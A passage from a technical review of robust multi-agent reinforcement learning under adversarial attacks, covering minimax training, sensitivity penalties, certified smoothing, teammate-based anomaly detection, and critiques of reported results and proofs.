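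Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, found a different instability. When the attacker kept up with the policy, the policy's entropy fell below 0.2 nats within a few iterations, so it explored very little. A policy that picks one action 95% of the time and another 5% has about that entropy.

### Over-caution and the price in normal operation

Even a perfect solution to the maximin problem can be a poor policy, because it is chosen as if the worst attack were certain. For example, a car that expects every other driver to try to hit it would never enter an intersection. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) reports that minimax training can be too pessimistic when agents share some or all of their goals.

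Robustness can also reduce performance when there is no attack. In the one-generator loop from the microgrid section, responding weakly to the voltage reading limited the effect of a false reading but also corrected less of a real voltage drop. A policy that learns to rely less on a sensor similarly loses information about real changes.

Training a policy against attacks can lower its reward when there is no attack, and the size of the loss depends on the attack used in training. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) altered the engine commands of a simulated lunar lander at every step of training. One version limited the sum of the changes to the two engine commands, and the other limited their Euclidean length. With the first limit, the average reward without an attack stayed at 2.21, and the reward under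 attack rose from 0.74 to 2.39. With the second, the reward without an attack fell to 1.74. Tan and colleagues suggest that attacks under the Euclidean limit spread over both engines and are harder to learn to resist.

Adversarial training sometimes improves normal performance instead. The power-grid agent's score without attacks rose from 41.2 to 56.3. An agent trained on random attacks for the same number of extra rounds reached only 42.2, so more training doesn't explain the rise. A more likely reason is that the simulated grid also loses lines to maintenance and bad weather, and an agent that has practised on the most damaging losses copes better with ordinary ones. Training against an attack that resembles nothing in normal operation offers no such benefit.

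### Assuming the worst of every other agent

M3DDPG, the minimax version of MADDPG, builds the attacker into the critic. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, had each agent assume that all the others would choose whatever actions hurt it most. Agent $i$'s critic learns the present reward plus the worst-case future:

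$$Q^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)=r^i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{b^{j},\,j\neq i}Q^i(s',b^1,\dots,b^n)\right],$$

where $b^i$ is the action that agent $i$'s own policy picks in the next state $s'$, and the minimum runs over everyone else's actions. Finding that minimum at every update would take too long, so the method takes one small step from the others' usual actions in the direction that lowers $Q^i$ fastest:

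$$\hat\epsilon^{\,j}=-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{a^j}Q^i}{\lVert\nabla_{a^j}Q^i\rVert}.$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how pessimistic the agent is. At $\alpha=0$ the method is ordinary MADDPG, and large values make learning unstable.

The experiments used four simple tasks in which two or three cooperating agents, drawn as moving dots, faced one opponent. In every task, the cooperating agents scored highest when they had trained with M3DDPG and their opponent with MADDPG, and lowest with the methods reversed. Li and colleagues then froze the cooperating agents and trained a new opponent from scratch to minimise their reward. In all four tasks, the M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward than the MADDPG agents. Li and colleagues plotted these results but did not state the size of the gains.

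This is a better test than most because the opponent was newly trained and adapted to the defence. But the attacker was never a teammate turned hostile, although the method also perturbs teammates' actions in training.

The M3DDPG paper acknowledges that using a single gradient step is a weakness. Suppose an opponent normally drives straight, which is worth 10 to the agent. A slight right turn would lower this to 9, and a hard left turn would lower it to 2. The gradient points right, so the agent prepares for the 9 and not the 2. As *ROMAX* (2021) explains, the step gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the agent underestimates how bad its worst case is. *ROMAX* replaces the step with a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose solution can bound the minimum from below.

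*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) notes that M3DDPG accounts for changes in the other agents' policies but not for false observations. A later test of M3DDPG under observation noise showed that training for one kind of attack can still help a little with another.

### Penalising sensitivity

That test appears in the work of Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. Their method, ERNIE, doesn't model an attacker's goals at all. It penalises a policy whose output changes a lot when its observation changes a little:

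$$R(o^i;\theta^i)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}D\!\left(\pi^i(o^i+\delta),\,\pi^i(o^i)\right).$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Training adds this penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, to the usual objective. Gradient steps search for the worst $\delta$, and the policy update accounts for how that $\delta$ would change with the policy. This leader-and-follower arrangement, called a Stackelberg game, is meant to make training steadier than updating each side without accounting for the other's response.

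The theoretical case rests on the policy's Lipschitz constant $L$, here for the total shift in its action probabilities. With rewards between −1 and 1, Bukharin and colleagues prove that falsified observations within $\varepsilon$ change the expected return by at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound is weaker than it seems because two returns can never differ by more than $2/(1-\gamma)$. It adds information only if $L\varepsilon$ is below $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the attack would have to shift the action probabilities by less than 0.01 in total for that to hold.

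A smooth policy may also be wrong for some plants. Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth, nearly optimal policy exists if the plant and the reward change smoothly with the state. A protective relay that disconnects a generator at a fixed voltage breaks that condition, at least near the threshold.

They tested ERNIE mainly on traffic lights. Four agents learned to control a two-by-two grid of junctions in undisturbed traffic, and then faced noisy observations, faster cars and different road layouts. The average rewards for agents trained with COMA, an algorithm that uses a central critic to judge each agent's contribution, were:

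| Test condition | COMA | COMA with ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | −94.0 | −78.4 |
| Observation noise 0.1 | −108.1 | −86.4 |
| Observation noise 1.0 | −113.2 | −102.5 |
| Faster cars | −108.5 | −91.7 |

ERNIE is ahead in every row, but 15.6 points of its 21.7-point lead at noise 0.1 are already there in the first row, without any disturbance. At noise 1.0 it loses 24.1 points from its undisturbed result, whereas plain COMA loses 19.3. The penalty seems to have helped the agents learn the task, perhaps because they trained on only about four hours of simulated traffic. The results are weaker evidence that it made the agents less sensitive to disturbance.

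The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. When copies of the trained agents filled a six-by-six grid, ERNIE raised the reward of agents trained with QCOMBO, a relative of Q-learning, from −320.7 to −152.6. With COMA, the reward fell slightly, from −330.6 to −337.3. ERNIE is fairly quick to train. Fifty training episodes of a three-agent navigation task took 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.1 for MADDPG and 3.3 for M3DDPG.

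These tests used random noise instead of directed attacks. Bukharin and colleagues came closer to an attack when they tested a variant called ERNIE-A, which penalises a team critic if its value changes sharply when one agent's action changes. They changed a randomly chosen agent's action for the worse 3% or 5% of the time, and ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than the two methods they compared it with.

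### Doubt about a teammate

M3DDPG assumes that all other agents are hostile and ordinary MARL assumes that none are, but an agent in a real team usually doesn't know whether its teammates are hostile. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), which introduced the EIR-MAPPO algorithm, models this uncertainty as a Bayesian game, where each player has a type that the others can't see. Here the type is either honest or Byzantine. Each agent holds a belief about its teammates' types, updates it as it watches them act, and uses it to choose its own actions.

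A hypothetical example shows why this can reduce over-caution. Suppose a vehicle believes there is a 10% chance that a teammate is Byzantine. Relying on the teammate is worth 10 if it is honest and −20 if it isn't, and acting alone is worth 4 either way. Relying on it has an expected value of $0.9\times10-0.1\times20=7$, so the vehicle cooperates. A maximin policy would act alone and receive 4.

Now the teammate fails to slow down for a crossing. Honest vehicles do this 5% of the time and Byzantine ones 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the teammate is Byzantine becomes

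$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.05}\approx0.57,$$

which is well above the 20% at which acting alone becomes the better choice. The vehicle stops relying on its teammate, and can start again if the teammate's later behaviour looks honest. This answers the worry that Liu and colleagues raised about excluding an honest agent for one odd action.

The 60% figure is the weak point. A Byzantine agent that knows how the others form their beliefs can behave correctly until an attack would do the most damage. Training therefore has to include attackers that hide, or the beliefs will be accurate only for attackers that are easy to detect.

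### Training on coordinated attacks

Agents trained against attacks on one agent at a time learn to help the agent under attack. The Wolfpack attack exploits this response. For example, a coordinated attacker can stall one warehouse robot so that a second leaves its own task to cover for it. The attacker then misleads the second robot on its way, and both tasks fail.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses its attack for training, in a framework called WALL. WALL assumes that the attacker can reach several agents in turn and can tell which ones will help an agent under attack. In tests with VDN, teams trained with WALL won more often than teams trained with other robust methods, including ERNIE, both with and without an attack. The tests covered several attackers, which matters because any method has an advantage against the attack it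 trained on.

### When no policy is best from every state

In ordinary reinforcement learning with one agent and full observation, there is a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, so a designer needn't know where the system will start. Under an observation attack, such a policy may not exist.

The standard model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker sees the true state $s$ and reports a state from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent acts on the report, but the plant's next state still depends on the true state.

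For example, a gantry might have to choose between speed limits of 70 and 30 on a road that is either clear or queued, when an attacker may report either condition as the other. A limit of 70 earns 1 on a clear road and 0 with a queue, and a limit of 30 earns the reverse. The best policy for a clear road is to post 70 whatever the report, and the best policy for a queue is to post 30 whatever the report. Each guarantees 1 in its own case, but no single policy can guarantee 1 in both, because an attacker who always reports "clear" gives the gantry the same input either way. Under that attack, a policy that posts 70 with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average on a clear road and $1-p$ with a queue.

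The remaining option is to choose a weaker target. Two targets are reasonable, and they call for different policies. If the road is clear 80% of the time, posting 70 gives an average of 0.8. If nobody knows how often queues occur, posting each limit half the time guarantees an average of 0.5 whether or not there is a queue.

On the first of these targets, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) showed in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that, for finite problems with a given distribution of starting states, the policies with the best worst-case return are exactly those that form the agent's half of a Nash equilibrium with the attacker, and that at least one such policy always exists. But *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* showed that with several agents, standard solution concepts, including a robust version of Nash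 equilibrium, can fail to exist.

### What memory adds

Most of this theory assumed that both sides react only to the present moment. An agent with a memory could notice that a report doesn't fit the ones before it. A 2020 paper by Huan Zhang and others, which introduced the model, had proved that no memoryless policy need be optimal from every state, and had left open whether memory would solve the problem. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that it doesn't. (The gantry shows why, since there is nothing to remember at the first decision.)

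They also give an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium between an agent and an attacker who both use memory. It splits each time step in two, so that the attacker chooses a report and the agent then acts, which turns the problem into a type of game that an existing solver can handle. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game and stops when the gap is small enough. The result is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy alone. (This $\epsilon$ is a tolerance on the result and has nothing to do with the attacker's budget.)

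Memory can help either side. In a two-step toy game, the agent's value was 0.25 when both sides were memoryless and 0 when both had memory. The attacker benefited because it could falsify differently depending on the agent's first action. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, memory helped the agent:

| Freeway setting | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Both sides have memory | 0.817 |
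| Both sides are memoryless | 0.759 |

With memory, the agent recovered about 59% of what it had lost to the attack. To get this result, the researchers had to alter the game by adding uncertainty about the starting position. In the original version, the agent could ignore the screen and win with a fixed sequence of moves, so false observations had no effect.

The method is far from ready for use on a power grid. It handles only one agent. In randomly generated games, every two extra steps of depth multiplied the running time by 20 to 30. A ten-step game, which would cover five minutes of traffic for the speed signs on Interstate 24, took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory.

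### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Adversarial training makes an attack fail more often in tests, but it doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail too. Randomised smoothing offers a proof, at the price of a different policy. The smoothed policy makes many copies of the observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the original policy on all of them and takes the most common action. If that action has probability $p_A$ under the noise, then no change to the observation with a Euclidean length below

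$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed policy's choice. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is 0.128. The proof works because a small shift barely changes the mixture of noisy copies, so a clear majority survives it.

The certificate covers only one decision by the smoothed policy. Suppose a warehouse robot must take three steps through a junction, an attacker can change each observation by a Euclidean distance of 0.10, and the radii for the three steps are 0.15, 0.12 and 0.03.

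The first two actions are certified but the third isn't, so the attacker may be able to make the robot stop in the middle of the junction. If it does, the robot receives observations it would never have met on its normal route. The radii computed along that route don't apply to these observations, so the trajectory as a whole isn't certified even though two of its three actions are.

Suppose instead that the third radius is 0.15 too. If the floor and the other robots behave as they would without an attack, the robot now provably completes its three steps. But the certificate guarantees only that the actions stay the same, so they are safe only if they were safe to begin with. Another robot with a failed brake, or one misled by the attacker, can enter the junction at the same moment, and the certified robot will drive into it with its action unchanged. Proving physical safety requires a model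 of the whole junction, including the stopping distances.

Statistical error adds up as well. In practice, $p_A$ is an estimate from samples, and Ahmed computed each radius with 99.9% confidence. Four robots that take 64 steps each make 256 decisions. Their 0.1% error rates can add up to about 26%, so the confidence that all 256 radii hold may be as low as 74%.

### A path-finding recipe and its cost

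Ahmed's study combines adversarial training with smoothing. Four robots share one policy and must reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles in about a tenth of the cells. Each robot sees a five-by-five window, recorded as 75 binary values that mark obstacles, other robots and a hint about the direction of its goal.

The first recipe, Adv-PPO, replaces 30% of the training observations with attacked ones. It calculates these attacks against a frozen copy of an ordinary PPO policy to avoid the collapse that occurred with a moving attacker. It also adds two sensitivity penalties, one for the worst change within the budget and one for random changes. It keeps the version of the policy that performs best under attack in separate tests, rather than the one with the highest normal reward.

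The second recipe starts from that policy and trains it further with a term called MACER, which rewards a larger certified radius. Ahmed tested all policies under 21 settings of gradient attacks and random sensor errors, and measured the share of robots that reached their goals:

| Training | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst of 21 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
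| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Adv-PPO, MACER added by imitation | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% |

The loss in normal performance looks negligible for the first two recipes. Each setting had 30 episodes with four robots, so the difference between 95.8% and 96.7% is one robot out of 120.

The last row shows that the same components can also produce a bad policy. This new policy learned from the recorded routes of the finished Adv-PPO policy. It had the largest average certified radius of all, 0.207, but was nearly useless even without an attack. Ahmed attributes the poor performance to the new policy straying into situations that the recordings didn't cover. A large certified radius is therefore not evidence of a good policy.

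The headline gain, from 2.5% to 77.5%, should be treated with some caution. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20. But in a separate check, a ten-step attack with the same budget and the best of five random starts left the ordinary PPO policy at 72.5%, even though more steps should normally make an attack stronger. These attacks are designed to change each robot's next action rather than to jam the team, so the one-step attack may have caused worse jams by accident. The second recipe still gave useful gains in the separate check, raising success from 72.5% to 82.5% at a budget of 0.20 and from 42.5% to 75.8% at 0.30.

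MACER's own contribution is smaller and less certain. It added 2.4 percentage points to the average over the attack settings (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9). The second recipe also trained for longer, with more exploration and a larger share of attacked observations, and no comparison separates the effects of these changes from the effect of the MACER term.

The robots don't run the smoothed policy, because smoothing cuts the success rate without an attack to about 65%, so the deployed policy has no certificate. Even the smoothed policy would have little protection against the attacks in the study. Its average certified radius is 0.141, while a shift of 0.20 in all 75 entries has a Euclidean length of 1.73. If the attacker changes every entry by the same amount, the radius covers a shift of only about 0.016 per entry.

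Rounding the observations would have been a much simpler defence against the gradient attacks. Genuine observations contain only zeros and ones, so rounding each entry to the nearer of the two would undo every change below 0.5, as with the discrete message codes in the section on communication. Ahmed deliberately put no processing between the sensor and the policy. Rounding wouldn't help against an attacker who inserts a complete false obstacle, and it can't be used with sensors that report continuous values, such as voltages or traffic speeds.

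## Detecting an attack, isolating the damage and recovering

Robust training can reduce the harm from an attack, but the operator still has to detect the attack, work out which agent or sensor is responsible, isolate it, keep the plant running in a reduced mode and eventually restore normal operation. A mistake in an early step affects the later ones. If the detector flags the wrong warehouse robot, for example, isolating it removes a healthy robot and leaves the compromised one running.

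### Agents that predict one another

A trained team behaves fairly predictably, so its members can watch each other. In a scheme by Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent $i$ trains a network to predict the next action of agent $j$ from agent $i$'s own observations. This happens after the team has finished learning, when the policies no longer change. In operation, agent $i$ scores what $j$ actually does:

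$$z_t^{ij}=\log\frac{p_t^{ij}(a_t^j)}{\max_a p_t^{ij}(a)}.$$

The most likely action scores 0 and less likely actions score below 0. Suppose the network gives a robot an 80% chance of going north, 15% of going east and 5% of staying. Staying then scores $\log(0.05/0.8)\approx-2.8$. If all actions were equally likely, each would score 0 and none would look suspicious. The observer averages the scores over recent steps and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

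This method works whether the attacker falsified the victim's observations or took over its actions, because the victim acts strangely in both cases. It doesn't need a model of the plant, but the observing agent must be able to see or infer its neighbour's actions.

Kazari and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across two StarCraft maps, a pursuit game and a food-gathering task, the AUC was at least 0.979 against an attacker that controlled the victim's actions, and 0.873 to 0.999 against Lin and colleagues' false-observation attack. On the larger StarCraft map, where battles last up to 150 steps, the detector raised an alarm within 10 steps on average for both attacks, with hardly any false alarms.

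### Threshold, delay and false alarms

Voltage settings and motor commands are continuous, so Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, predict a Gaussian distribution over actions instead of a list of probabilities. If the prediction is accurate, the score of an action with $d$ components has mean $m=-d/2$ and variance $\sigma^2=d/2$ in every situation. An attack then shows up as a shift in the mean, which a standard test called CUSUM (cumulative sum) can detect:

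$$c_t=\max\left\{0,\;c_{t-1}+\frac{m-z_t}{\sigma}-w\right\}.$$

The counter adds up surprise beyond an allowance $w$. It never falls below zero, so a long period of good behaviour can't offset an agent's later surprise. A second counter runs in the opposite direction and detects agents that match their predictions too closely.

Take an action with two components, so that $m=-1$ and $\sigma=1$, and let $w=0.5$. If an attack makes every action score −3, each step adds $2-0.5=1.5$ to the counter. It reads 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, and passes a threshold of 5 on the fourth step. Without an attack it also passes the threshold now and then by chance. If the scores are independent and exactly Gaussian in origin, the two thresholds below compare as follows:

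| Threshold | Delay under this attack | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 steps | about 190 steps |
| 10 | 7 steps | about 3,700 steps |

The detection delay of CUSUM grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For example, waiting three more steps makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. But *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) proves that when a central CUSUM test combines the sensors' readings, one compromised sensor can make the delay grow in direct proportion to that time. False alarms that are 20 times rarer may then require a delay 20 times longer. The paper also gives a distributed test that restores logarithmic growth.

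Even 3,700 steps between false alarms can be a short time. With one such counter per gantry on Interstate 24, each gantry would raise a false alarm about every 31 hours, but the 67 gantries together would raise one about every 28 minutes. In the four-generator microgrid, where agents act 200 times a second, each counter would raise one in less than 20 seconds. An AUC calculated per episode doesn't measure how often false alarms occur.

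### Attacks that stay below the threshold

In the same example, an attack whose actions score −1.4 adds $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ at each step, so the counter stays at zero. An adaptive attacker can learn to choose actions that keep it there. In both studies, Kazari and colleagues trained attackers that knew the detector and lost reward for surprising actions.

In most of the 2023 tasks, an attacker that wanted to stay hidden had to act so much like the healthy agent that it did less harm. The exception was the food-gathering task, where an attacker trying to stay hidden did as much damage as one that ignored the detector, and the team caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common for them to judge each other, or that the task may have needed such exact coordination that a tiny change ruined it.

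The 2025 study used four simulated tasks. In the table, the first number in each cell is the loss of team reward as a share of the loss from the most damaging attack, and the second is the AUC:

| Attack | Walking robots | Pursuit | Pursuit with hiding places | Pistons moving a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 66% / 0.995 | 91% / 0.843 | 66% / 0.677 | 18% / 0.997 |
| Small gradient changes to actions | 32% / 0.674 | 31% / 0.653 | 27% / 0.884 | 9% / 0.581 |
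| Attacker trained to avoid the detector | 81% / 0.954 | 88% / 0.968 | 69% / 0.912 | 61% / 0.876 |

Evading detection usually reduces the damage an attack does, but not always by much. In Kazari and colleagues' task with hiding places, random actions lowered the reward from 37.6 to 30.4, with a detection AUC of 0.677. They call this loss negligible, though it was two thirds of the worst loss, and conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can stay partly hidden. But small changes to the actions also did about a third of the worst damage in two tasks and were hard to detect in both.

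*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found a similar trade-off for a single agent in a power system. A tightly limited attack passed a statistical test that compared false observations with genuine ones, but the limit also reduced the harm. Differences between successive observations might still have revealed the attack.

### From an alarm to a culprit

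Because each observer keeps a separate counter for each neighbour, an alarm also shows which neighbour is suspect. With two victims, the 2025 detector still had an AUC of at least 0.983 for flagging both. A detector that used only the observer's own observations had an AUC of at most 0.61 and couldn't identify a suspect.

The false-alarm rates in both studies count only episodes without an attack, so they don't measure how often observers wrongly flag a healthy teammate during one. Such errors could well occur when healthy agents correct for a compromised one, the cooperative resistance that Zhu and colleagues describe. A predictor that has learned only normal behaviour may predict the correcting agents' actions as poorly as the compromised agent's.

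In the experiments, one healthy observer was enough to raise the alarm, but if a team always acted on one accusation, any compromised agent could get a healthy one excluded. If up to $H$ agents may be hostile, requiring $H+1$ accusers ensures that at least one is honest. In a line of speed signs with $H=1$, both of a sign's neighbours would have to accuse it, so the signs at the two ends, which have only one neighbour each, could never be excluded.

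### Detectors built on physical models

Control engineers usually detect faults by comparing measurements with what a model of the plant predicts. Suppose water flows at 0.1 cubic metres a minute into a closed tank with a floor of two square metres, so the level must rise by 5 centimetres a minute. If the sensor reports no rise after one minute and its error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the residual (the gap between measurement and prediction) is five standard deviations, which would occur by chance less than once in a million readings. A chi-squared detector squares such residuals, adds them over a window and compares the sum with a threshold.

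*An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses a learning agent to choose the threshold and window of a chi-squared detector while a second agent learns to inject false data. Once the detector raises an alarm, a third agent chooses control inputs to cancel the attack.

Physical models and action predictors catch different failures. If a compromised agent drains a tank, the level falls as the physical model predicts and the residual stays near zero, but a teammate's action predictor may flag the action as unusual. If an attacker slightly falsifies the level reading and the agent barely reacts, the action predictors miss the attack, but the physical model may detect it. An attacker who falsifies all the relevant sensor readings consistently can evade the physical model too.

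Model-based detectors also need an accurate model, which is unavailable for many learned systems. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a single agent, a detector that monitors the agent's own estimates of future reward needs a learning time of the same order as a model-based one. This result ignores constant factors, so the model-free detector could still take several times longer to learn in practice.

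### A learned adversary on an industrial testbed

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested evasion on physical equipment. The testbed used an industrial Siemens controller to mix liquids, along with commercial network and firewall hardware. Two learning agents carried out the attack, one choosing when to interfere and the other choosing how. They aimed to lower product quality and wear out equipment gradually without alerting five neural intrusion detectors.

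The learned adversary reduced recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches, by 17.34% to 27.61% in black-box tests, 28.96% to 69.24% in grey-box tests and up to 99.95% in white-box tests. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors based on physical invariants, which are relations that always hold in a healthy plant, such as the one between inflow and tank level. The result is therefore evidence against relying on neural detectors alone, but not against detection in general.

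### Isolation and reduced operation

Trimmed aggregation can drop an agent's messages, but the agent's actuators keep running. To isolate a physical agent, the operator has to take away its control of the plant, for example by stopping a robot or disconnecting a generator. The rest of the system must then operate without it.

Networked microgrids show why isolating the damage is difficult. Suppose microgrid A has 400 kilowatts of load and 300 of generation, and imports the other 100 from microgrid B. An alarm points to B's controller, so the operator disconnects the two microgrids. A must then drop 100 kilowatts of load or use stored energy, and a 50-kilowatt-hour battery would last half an hour. A's agents may also have no experience running it alone, especially if they learned while the microgrids were connected. Resilient control therefore also needs training or hand-written rules for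 the separated state.

Within one microgrid, a generator can give up secondary control and run on droop alone, which makes it immune to false messages but leaves a small voltage error. Switching to a conventional secondary controller is riskier. Going by the four-generator study, an operator who responded to a sensor attack by switching from PPO to MPC could more than double the voltage deviation. An attacker who knew this could set off the alarm to force the switch. The right fallback depends on what the attacker has compromised, so the operator needs to identify it even when not planning to exclude any agent.

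Few studies measure what a response achieves. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025), a set of slides for a talk, compares the win rates of several methods under attack without naming the task or the attack. A MAPPO team never won. EIR-MAPPO, the method that estimates which teammates are hostile, won 35% of the time. A team with detection and response won 36%, and an "oracle", presumably one that has immediate information about which agents are compromised, won 75%. If so, late or mistaken detection roughly halved the win rate that a response could have achieved.

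The remaining agents can also adapt without waiting for an alarm. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) extends the Bayesian approach to attackers whose goal is unknown. Kazari and Dán group possible attackers into a finite number of types and train the team for all of them. They report better results than existing methods under a wide variety of attacks.

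### When the alarm is false

Isolation causes some loss whether or not the attack is real. In the microgrid example, an hour of separation without a battery reduces supply by 100 kilowatt-hours. If ignoring a real attack would reduce it by 500, isolation is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is above 20%.

Now suppose that attacks happen on one day in 1,000, and that the detector catches 99% of them but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal days. After an alarm, the probability of an attack is only

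$$\frac{0.001\times0.99}{0.001\times0.99+0.999\times0.01}\approx0.09.$$

The operator should not isolate B yet. If a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 91% and isolation is clearly the better choice. An action predictor and a physical model are good candidates for the two detectors because they rely on different evidence.

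But their errors won't always be independent, because a new production target or a closed road lane can make every learned predictor wrong at once. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such ordinary changes in a small communication task and argues that agents should detect a change before deciding how to adapt. Once a change is detected, the operator still has to work out whether anyone caused it deliberately. Frequent false alarms may also lead operators to ignore the detector, as the power-system study warns.

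### HAMARL: defenders, a coordinator and an attacker

*Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) combines detection and response in one learning system, HAMARL, which defends a simulated factory with eight subsystems and 64 sensors. Each subsystem has a local defender that can raise an alert, quarantine the subsystem or install a software patch. A global coordinator receives summaries from the defenders and can separate parts of the network, patch several subsystems or restart compromised computers. A third kind of agent attacks the factory, and all the agents train together with PPO.

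A local defender earns 1 for a correct detection and loses 0.2 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed attack. If staying silent on a normal step earns nothing, the defender should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds one in eleven. The penalty for a false alarm is the same for every subsystem, regardless of how much harm a needless quarantine would do there. The coordinator's reward does count downtime, however.

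Alqithami measures damage with a compromise ratio, the average share of subsystems under the attacker's control over $T$ steps:

$$\varrho=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[i\in\operatorname{Comp}(t)].$$

$\operatorname{Comp}(t)$ is the set of compromised subsystems at step $t$. If one of eight subsystems is compromised for 64 of 100 steps, the ratio of compromised subsystem-steps to all subsystem-steps is $64/800=0.08$. If all eight are compromised together for 8 of the 100 steps, the ratio is also 0.08, although the factory may have stopped completely. The ratio therefore needs a second figure for the worst moment, such as the largest number of subsystems compromised at any one step, $\max_t |\operatorname{Comp}(t)|$.

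A theorem in the paper states that the long-run ratio $\varrho$ stays below 1 if the defenders' penalty $c$ per compromised subsystem is large enough compared with the attacker's reward $r_a$. This would be a weak guarantee, since a ratio of 0.99 satisfies it. The proof also doesn't establish it. The proof starts from $r_a\varrho N-c\varrho N\le0$ and concludes that $\varrho\le r_a/c$, but if $\varrho$ isn't zero, it cancels from the inequality. That leaves only $r_a\le c$, which doesn't limit the ratio. A large penalty also can't help defenders who have no effective action. Alqithami reports no measured value of the ratio.

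The detection results, averaged here over the three training runs in the paper, were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Mean time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.51 | 0.48 | 50.2% | 99 |
| MARL without a coordinator | 0.93 | 0.70 | 6.7% | 500 |
| HAMARL | 0.93 | 0.70 | 6.7% | 500 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Alqithami writes that HAMARL substantially outperforms traditional MARL and keeps detection rates above 90%, but the table shows no advantage from the coordinator and a recall of 70%. With 24 defenders, HAMARL also took about seven times as long to train. The fixed rules detected attacks five times faster, but their alarms were almost uninformative because they were about as frequent without an attack as with one.

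### Does joint PPO training reach a local Nash equilibrium?

Alqithami also claims that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by slightly changing its own policy. The proof sketch and the longer proof in the appendix both rely on two steps, neither of which holds in general: that the updates settle at a stationary point, where every agent's gradient is zero, and that such a point is a local equilibrium.

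A zero gradient doesn't imply an equilibrium. If an agent's return is $x^2$, the gradient is zero at $x=0$, but the return is lowest there and a small move in either direction increases it.

Convergence can fail too. Suppose an attacker picks one of two subsystems and a defender guards one. The defender earns 1 if they pick the same one and loses 1 otherwise, and the attacker gets the opposite. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the defender's and attacker's probabilities of picking the first subsystem exceed one half. The defender's expected return is $4xy$, and the only equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. With a step size of $\eta/4$, following the gradients gives

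$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step takes the pair further from the equilibrium, as in the cycling that can occur in self-play. The proof requires step sizes that shrink over time, but shrinking them only slows the outward drift. PPO's clipping limits how far a policy moves in one update but doesn't turn the update towards the equilibrium.

HAMARL may still converge in practice, and the three runs gave similar results. But convergence would not show that it had reached an equilibrium, and even a local equilibrium would give no guarantee against an attacker who switches to a completely different strategy.

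### Attackers the team never identifies

An observer may never get enough evidence to identify some attackers. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a central learner that plans all the agents' actions. An unknown, fixed group of agents sees the plan and may replace its own planned actions. The learner observes only its plan, the reward and the resulting state.

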